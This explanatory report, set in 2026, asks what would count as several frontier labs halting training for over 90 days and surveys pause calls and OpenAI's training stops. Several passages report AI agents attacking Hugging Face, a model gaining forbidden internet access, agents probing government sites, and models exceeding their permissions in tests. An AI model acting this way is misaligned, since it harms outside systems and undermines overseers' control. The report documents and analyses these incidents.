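# When several frontier AI labs would halt training for more than 90 days

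## What counts as a halt to frontier training

A halt to frontier AI training is a hypothetical event in which several frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, publicly stop training new ones for months. A government or a supplier of computing could force a halt, or the labs could choose one themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each held back some training over safety and security, and headlines used "pause" for quite different things. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said in August that the two companies were slowing or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". Whether that is right depends on which work counts, and that depends on how a lab makes a model.

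### The stages of training

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote. Each training run is one continuous job on a large set of chips. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

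Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and the lab adjusts the model's weights according to how the attempts score. Earlier progress came mostly from bigger pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 a growing share of progress has come from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing when the model is used. A company that stopped pretraining but continued RL could therefore still be making its models more capable.

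The lab also evaluates the model, testing what it can do and how it behaves, then lets its own staff use it and finally releases it to customers. Internal use and release both consist of inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. Internal use matters because a lab that had stopped every training run could still have coding agents (models that write and run code with little supervision) preparing the next one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of these agents at more than $600 a day by mid-August 2026.

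Any of these stages can stop while the others continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to RL on the latest models meant for deployment, and a hold on the largest planned RL run while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, delayed the full internal deployment of another, and suspended the general release of new frontier models. It has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable successors, which limits internal use but doesn't stop training.

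Stopping work on one model does not idle a lab either. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week the allocation of chips to Astra-class RL fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class jobs had been about a quarter of the RL work in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI itself concluded that when new controls arrive, computing power shifts to other uses inside the lab.

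### Halts, delays and release holds

Five American companies make up the usual list of frontier labs in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). None of the first three has kept the market lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It is less clear whether Moonshot, a Chinese firm, belongs on the list. It competes using open models, which anyone can download, and the research institute Epoch AI puts open models only about four months behind closed ones. A halt by any two of the five American companies would plainly involve more than one frontier lab, but people would dispute whether a halt by OpenAI and Moonshot did.

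A halt is a stop to all of a company's frontier training, including both pretraining and RL. A delay means a planned training run starts later while other work continues. A release hold keeps a trained model from customers but does not affect training.

News reports can confuse delaying a training run with pausing one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic "paused training" of its next model, then reports that the company told investors it had delayed pretraining. Holding back a release can also be mistaken for a halt to training, because release holds can last a long time. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song,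 New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on the company, cites his statement that it held back a later model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. Both holds lasted well over 90 days, but neither was a halt to training.

The labs call what they are doing "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Pacing might slow training a good deal without stopping it for even a day.

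### Orders, requests and choices

Government gating means that a lab must satisfy a state's order, request or permit requirement before it continues work. An order has legal force. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the company responded by suspending both for everyone. That order governed access to finished models rather than training.

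A request has no legal force, so a lab can refuse it, though it may lose goodwill by doing so. Requests are also the hardest kind of gating to detect from outside, since officials and executives may both prefer to present the result as the company's idea. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a White House official made a point of describing this as the company's choice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans.

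A halt required by a company's own policy is still voluntary, because the company can change the policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) traced the Astra decision to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that committed the company to pausing development of a model once it reached a "Critical" level of risk. Anthropic had a comparable commitment to pause training but rolled it back in February 2026, as Axios pointed out.

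Cloud gating occurs when the company that provides a lab's computing refuses to serve it, suspends the service or attaches a condition. Anthropic's spending commitments show how exposed a lab can be to its suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists agreements by Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029. The SpaceXAI contract makes one frontier lab a major supplier of another.

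### A five-part test

Five questions sort a real halt from the things that resemble one.

1. Did more than one frontier lab stop, at the same time?
2. Did both pretraining and large RL runs stop?
3. Did the stop last more than 90 consecutive days?
4. What cause did the labs or the authorities publicly give, and was it government or cloud gating?
5. Did anyone besides the company confirm it?

The word "large" in the second question allows for small experiments, which OpenAI and Anthropic both continued during their 2026 stops. There is no agreed line between large and small, but a run can reasonably be called large if the lab means it to produce or improve its most capable model. The third question includes the word "consecutive" because a lab could otherwise add up short interruptions over a year while training at full speed between them. OpenAI's September stop lasted 11 days, according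 to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and several stops of that length would not have the same effect as one long one.

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's, is the obvious source of confirmation for the fifth question, but the evaluator's presence alone is not confirmation. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the two groups had not verified the repairs. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not yet given evaluators the full employee-like access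 they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Suppose OpenAI and Google both lost confidence in their safeguards, stopped all frontier training on the same day for four months, and let evaluators confirm it. That halt would fail only the fourth question, on cause, because no government or cloud provider forced it. While it lasted, it would hold back the two companies' models as much as an ordered halt would. But labs that chose to stop can restart whenever they judge themselves ready, without the permission that labs under an order would need. A voluntary safety halt therefore deserves its own verdict, a pass on everything but cause. Grouping it with a two-week interruption would hide the more important fact that it met every other condition.

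As of 3 December 2026, no known event passes the whole test, and none would pass even without the question of cause.

### Two stops of 100 days

The first and third questions interact. For example, Lab A might stop all its frontier training from day 1 to day 100, and Lab B might do the same from day 61 to day 160. Each lab would have stopped for 100 days, but the two halts would overlap for only 40 days, from day 61 to day 100.

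Labs A and B pass if the test requires only that each stop for more than 90 days and that the stops overlap at some point, but they fail by a wide margin if the overlap itself must exceed 90 days. Two stops of equal length *L* that begin *d* days apart overlap for *L* − *d* days. If each stop lasts 100 days, lab B would have to stop no more than nine days after lab A for the overlap to reach 91 days. When the lengths differ, the overlap runs from the later start to the earlier finish. Including a third lab can shorten the overlap but can't lengthen it.

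The strict reading fits the idea of a joint halt better. Lab B trained freely for the first 60 days of the episode and lab A for the last 60, so each could catch up or pull ahead while the other was halted. The loose reading has some merit, since each lab did give up 100 days of training. A headline that "several labs halted for more than 90 days" is compatible with both readings, so a forecaster or legislator would have to say in advance which one applies.

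### Why 90 days

Ninety days is about the length of one very large pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis, indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. A lab that stops for 90 days therefore loses roughly the time it would need for a run like that, whereas it may be able to absorb a two-week stop in the ordinary slack of its schedule.

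If open models trail the leaders by about four months and their developers keep working, a three-month halt by the leaders could close most of the gap. Customers would also notice, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Labs would still have to pay for computing. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, or more than $9 billion over 90 days, though it could earn some of that back by using idle training chips for inference.

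The exact cutoff of 90 days is still arbitrary, since a confirmed joint halt of 85 days would matter nearly as much but would not count. The cutoff could also be confused with Amodei's proposal that the law should make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. That wait would restrict what a lab does with a model after training it, and other training could continue throughout.

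### The lab between runs

All of this assumes that the lab had a training run to stop. Labs leave gaps between their largest pretraining runs because these runs use chips needed for other work. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. He thought a model a hundred times larger than the last might be feasible every three years. Smaller pretraining runs are more frequent, but labs seldom publish start and end dates, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate the usual gap between runs.

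A lab that keeps its training schedule secret can announce a halt that doesn't change its plans. For example, a lab might finish pretraining in October, having always planned to start its next run in February. On 1 November, it could announce that, out of concern for safety, it will do no pretraining for 90 days. The halt would end at the end of January, so the lab could keep its promise and still start the February run on time.

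Anthropic's delayed start raises the same doubt in a milder form. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin in January. But it concedes that something probably did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. There are also signs that the delay is slowing Anthropic's capabilities work, though these again come from the company itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's account that dozens of engineers have moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that the smaller research that continues will make up only part of the lost time.

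Asking whether a lab has also stopped its large RL runs helps identify halts in which the lab gives nothing up because it was between pretraining runs. OpenAI's chip figures show RL under way on several classes of model at once, so a lab like that would give something up by stopping its large RL runs at any point in its pretraining schedule. Stopping midway through a pretraining run is even stronger evidence of a real halt, because the lab has already committed the chips and has a half-trained model that it cannot sell.

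## Calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the best-known call for a halt, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, though most signatories were not training AI models themselves. They asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model, released about a week earlier.

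The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. But the letter contained no method of verification, and its threshold made one hard to devise, because a lab can't measure whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4 until it has at least partly trained it. A limit in FLOP could have been checked before training, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took.

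No major lab announced a pause. Over the next six months, Google said that it was training Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2. Musk, despite having signed the letter, launched a competing lab, xAI, in July. Claude 2 and Llama 2 were compatible with the letter, since neither was clearly stronger than GPT-4. The letter applied more clearly to Gemini, which Google meant as a rival to GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5. If so, OpenAI could have joined the pause, at least at first, without giving anything up.

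OpenAI's leaders preferred to talk about oversight. Their *Governance of superintelligence*, published two months into the proposed six-month pause, argued that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems. It also defended building the technology, saying it would lead to a much better world.

The Future of Life Institute published another letter in 2025, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. This letter did set conditions for lifting the ban: strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely. But nobody had built a superintelligence, and a lab could always argue that its current training run would not produce one.

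### The employees' letter of July 2026

The next large letter came from employees of frontier AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few short paragraphs, on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,293, from about a dozen companies, two days later (Infobae, *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

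The signatories included people with authority over training. Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. According to a tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the headcounts come from LinkedIn. thezvi also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

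They all asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signatories did not ask any company to stop or slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

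The people who supported this modest request disagreed widely about how much to slow AI. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes his colleague Dean Ball as expecting only a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. Signing is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would vote to stop a training run.

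OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies within hours. In its endorsement, OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", when AI progress might have accelerated too far. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

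### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei no longer thought preparing for a slowdown was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the labs had to slow their progress now, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

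His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check its safety practices, its training processes and the alignment of its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

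Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow progress. The second and third steps would limit progress, but they need rival companies or foreign governments to agree. Agreement could take longer than six months, which is how soon Amodei thought the danger might arrive. He also ruled out reading his title as a call for a halt, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

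Amodei thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how dangerous models behave. He argued that current models do go wrong in instructive ways, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument against pausing in 2023 for alignment research, but a weaker one against the letter's other aim of having shared protocols and outside audits in place before dangerous models arrived.

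Altman replied almost immediately that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* adds that he supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Musk also backed the idea, while President Trump was sceptical. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes major developers in general as supporting Amodei. The concrete part of Altman's reply was about evaluator access and did not settle how fast labs may train.

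Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had set out their positions in July. Hassabis wanted a body that would review models before launch, which could delay releases but would not by itself stop training. Zuckerberg was hostile to the whole discussion. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, signed the employees' letter, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web interpreted this as a split within Meta. It also means that Zhao's signature could not be taken as Meta's consent.

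### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, hours after Amodei published a second essay with proposals for legislation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the limits apply to some later, stronger system.

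The statement says that the limit should exist but should rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a lab should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the reasoning for a limit, which is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

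To locate the thresholds OpenAI suggests perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a text has *N* words and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually came in position *i*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 8.

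Perplexity is an attractive measure because it takes little compute to calculate and falls fairly smoothly as pretraining improves. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki has conceded that labs' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Labs use RL to produce much of that gain, so a cap on perplexity alone could limit pretraining while RL kept making models more capable. OpenAI also calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

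The statement commits OpenAI to very little. The company will publish its perplexity scores over time, though it regards them as commercially sensitive. It also vows that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and asks every frontier lab to promise the same. But OpenAI does not define surrender, so nobody could show that it had broken the vow. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the post does not specify where the first limit is, who would check compliance, or what would follow a breach.

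In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little too harsh on the second principle. If an outside body set the thresholds and judged the safeguards, a lab that failed would have to stop, possibly for a long time. But as written, the principle would let OpenAI set its own threshold, judge its own safeguards and carry on.

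### What the labs released that autumn

AI labs kept announcing new frontier models while the executives wrote about slowing down. OpenAI announced Astra in early September, and Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* the next day. Reuters reported Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. On 30 September, according to 9to5Google, Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first.

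These releases show that agreeing to pace the frontier did not stop labs from releasing finished models that month. They are weaker evidence about training, because a lab could release one model on the day it stopped training the next. Ten days is far too short to train a frontier model, so Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on Opus 5.5 before Amodei published. OpenAI did briefly stop training its most capable models that month, and Anthropic later postponed its next pretraining run.

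### The marks of a call without a stop

A lab that is about to stop training can name the run, the date it will stop and the conditions for resuming, and it doesn't need its rivals' consent. The four main calls for a pause since 2023 lack most of these features.

| Call | Run to stop | Start | Condition for resuming | Whose action it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Any run for a system above GPT-4 | Immediately | Six months at least | All key labs, or else governments |
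| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | None | None | The US government and other countries |
| Amodei, September 2026 | None | None | None | Nobody for evaluators; other labs and governments for limits on progress |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | None | None | Adequate safeguards at each threshold, with no threshold set | Other labs, through shared standards |

The 2023 letter was the most specific of the four calls, but few of its signatories could stop a frontier training run. By 2026 the people who could were signing and writing such calls, but the calls no longer included dates or durations. Some of this vagueness comes from trying to get many people to sign. thezvi defends the vagueness of the employees' letter, arguing that it went about as far as it could without losing important signatories.

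Amodei's November announcement put off a particular training run until January. UA.News reports that he would extend the delay if security work had not progressed enough by then. He did not wait for OpenAI or Google to do the same. This was only a delay, but unlike a promise to pace, it gave Anthropic a date to keep or miss.

Company policies have sometimes been more definite than the public calls. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg demanding that they pause development. He quoted the commitments to pause in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, and Meta's 2025 promise to stop development at a critical level of risk that it could not contain. Each pledge had a trigger, but the company decided when the trigger had been reached and how much work to stop. OpenAI did invoke its critical threshold for Astra, and thezvi notes that Altman still meant to release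 the model soon.

### Whether stopping alone achieves anything

The labs' defenders think it is reasonable to call for a pause that depends on others. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. The pressure to continue is heavy because roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Secrecy adds to the problem, and OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Experts told Nolan that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules for verifying whether a slowdown is happening.

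Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disputes the premise. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he argues that the situation is now so dangerous that doing capabilities research at a frontier lab is irrational for anyone, whatever the others do. Suppose a lab gains *G* by continuing and would lose *L* in a catastrophe, and that stopping alone would lower the chance of catastrophe by *d*. The lab should then stop alone if *d* × *L* is greater than *G*. Defenders of continuing argue that rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway, so *d* is close to zero and stopping achieves nothing. Irving replies that when one lab stops, it becomes easier for the next to follow, which makes *d* larger. He grants that the conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is.

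Nobody has a good estimate of *d*, and it probably differs between rivals. An American lab could hope to shame its American competitors, who share its staff, its customers and many of its worries. Shame would probably work less well on developers in China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, and an article in The Next Web said the employees' letter partly conceded the point.

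Even if the defenders' premises are accepted, the calls could have included a conditional promise. A lab that fears falling behind can still promise to stop all frontier training on a given date if two named rivals do the same and let evaluators confirm it. The lab would give up nothing unless the rivals accepted, and the offer would reveal which company was holding out. None of the 2026 statements contains such a promise. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a signatory, came close when he said that labs should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

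Critics suspect that the labs don't want to stop. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the employees' letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others think incumbents are using safety rules to keep newcomers out. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, or shaping its industry's rules to hamper competitors. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok responds that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is happening openly and the public is wary of the industry.

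Tabarrok's answer is only partly reassuring, since a company can campaign in public while lobbying in private. UA.News itself describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress until someone leaked it in October. But a wish to hamper competitors does not explain why a lab would stop its own training while those competitors continue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged the competitive cost of slowing down, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI calls the cost of its September stop "real" but gives no figure.

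## OpenAI's training stops, July to October 2026

OpenAI stopped some part of its frontier work four times between July and October 2026. In July it paused some of the internal use of its models. Over the following weeks it paused RL on models it meant to release and held back its largest planned RL run. In September it stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. The first three stops overlapped and followed the same incident, so they can fairly count as one. *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, counts them that way, calling the September stop the second pause in three months.

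### The July shutdowns

In the incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased research model. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

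On 20 July, according to the technical report OpenAI later published on the incident, the company blocked the test from running and cut outside network access for the part of its research systems where the test had run. By 23 July staff believed they had shut down all work with the research model's family, and they had locked away its weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model and models derived from it.

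On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first notice of the incident to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day it shut down another little-used version from the same family that its first search had missed. OpenAI took nine days to turn off everything it meant to, even though it had full access to its systems and every reason to search them thoroughly.

The stop on this one model may have lasted more than 90 days, since OpenAI set no end date. But the model was a prototype that the company never intended to release, and OpenAI could still train others.

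OpenAI also imposed a broader restriction in July, pausing inference with frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. RL depends on inference because a model has to produce attempts at its tasks before those attempts can be scored, so the pause would have interrupted RL on many coding tasks. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume, so the pause has no single end date. The company made it public on 18 August.

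### Two weeks without some RL, and a longer hold

By late July, AI safety experts had told Fortune that the models behind the attack might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development. On 6 August, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

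OpenAI gave details on 18 August, when it disclosed the two-week RL pause and the hold on its largest planned RL run. It had used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI wanted more evidence from them that its models were aligned before it went ahead with the large one.

Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. IT Brief New Zealand describes a separate case in which OpenAI suspended internal use of one model and later restored limited use under stricter controls. Those measures restricted how staff could use the model, not its training.

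OpenAI's posts don't give dates for the two-week pause. It followed OpenAI's discovery of the July incident, so it can't have begun much before 20 July. OpenAI's post of 18 August describes the pause in the past tense, so it must have begun by 4 August.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) names the attack as the trigger. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it also pointed to the cyberattack capabilities of Astra, its unreleased model. Earlier signs from Astra may have contributed, but OpenAI did not determine that Astra might be at the Critical level until 7 August, at least three days after the two-week pause must have begun, so the formal finding came too late to be the trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, fits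 better with the attack as the explanation, because it describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden the company's training infrastructure. The 7 August finding does explain the extra restrictions on Astra that began that day.

*Path to Astra* also reports that OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, which ended the longer hold. The two posts don't make clear whether the run had already begun when OpenAI stopped it. In August the company called it a "planned" run, which suggests a delay, but in September it described restarting a run it had "previously paused", which suggests an interruption. In either case, the hold lasted at most about 39 days, from 20 July to 28 August.

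Other work stayed on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August many Astra and cyber-related research workloads were still paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs and gave no date for resuming them.

OpenAI had some evidence to support the restart. It built a test based on the July incident to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

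The order of events also shows how much freedom OpenAI's policy gave it. According to Fortune, the policy required a pause at the Critical level to allow time for further protections. OpenAI restarted the large run, apparently for a future version of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra had reached that level. It could argue that it had already paused on preliminary evidence and put the protections in place. Pausing early is reasonable, since waiting for a confirmed finding would mean training through the riskiest period, but it also meant that OpenAI announced a Critical model without a new pause in training.

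### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model briefly gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. That announcement was public by 25 September.

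OpenAI says the incident of 20 September caused the pause. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead tied it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The Insider mentions similar incidents as background. OpenAI had disclosed the government-site incidents only hours before the pause became known, which may be why coverage connected the two.

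Some wire copy gives the wrong date for that incident. The version that NDTV carried puts it on 2 September, most likely because someone dropped the zero from "20". Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI dated the incident to 20 September. The Tribune also quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September too.

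The broader stop may have lasted slightly less than eleven days. OpenAI first stopped the affected run and then extended the pause to "all other" work. If the extension began only around the time of the announcement, most of the paused work stopped for about a week.

It is less clear whether pretraining stopped. In OpenAI's phrase, "with tool-use" could describe only inference, in which case the pause covered all training of the most capable models. If it describes all three activities, the pause probably excluded ordinary pretraining, because a model doesn't use tools while learning from a fixed body of data. The restart announcement favours the second reading, since OpenAI said only that it had resumed RL and internal inference, but there may have been no large pretraining run to resume.

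During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access for frontier training. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October, when The Straits Times and others reported it. A forecaster relying on public statements would have counted a pause of 33 days from 20 September, when it had lasted only 11.

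The four stops compare as follows.

| | Inference in research clusters | RL on models for deployment | Largest planned RL run | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Frontier-model runs that could execute code or use internet tools | RL on the latest models meant for release | One large RL run, apparently for a future version of Astra | RL, evaluation and internal inference with tools; pretraining unclear |
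| What went on | Inference without those abilities | Other training | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models |
| Start | About 20 July | Between 20 July and 4 August | No earlier than about 20 July | 20 September |
| End | Gradual | Two weeks later, by 18 August | 28 August | 1 October |
| Stop disclosed | 18 August | 18 August, after it had ended | 18 August, while still in force | By 25 September |
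| End disclosed | 18 August, in part | 18 August | 1 September | 23 October |
| Stated cause | Hugging Face incident | Security after Hugging Face, and rising capabilities | The same, plus the need for evidence of alignment | A research model's unauthorized internet access |
| Condition for resuming | Each workload meets new controls | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |

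OpenAI itself judged whether each condition in the last row had been met. None required an outside body to agree before training restarted.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during that month's stop, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do.

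The release hold on GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the training pause. OpenAI said it withheld the model because of how it behaved in tests, and paused training because of a breach of the research environment. Restarting training on 1 October therefore didn't settle whether customers would get the model.

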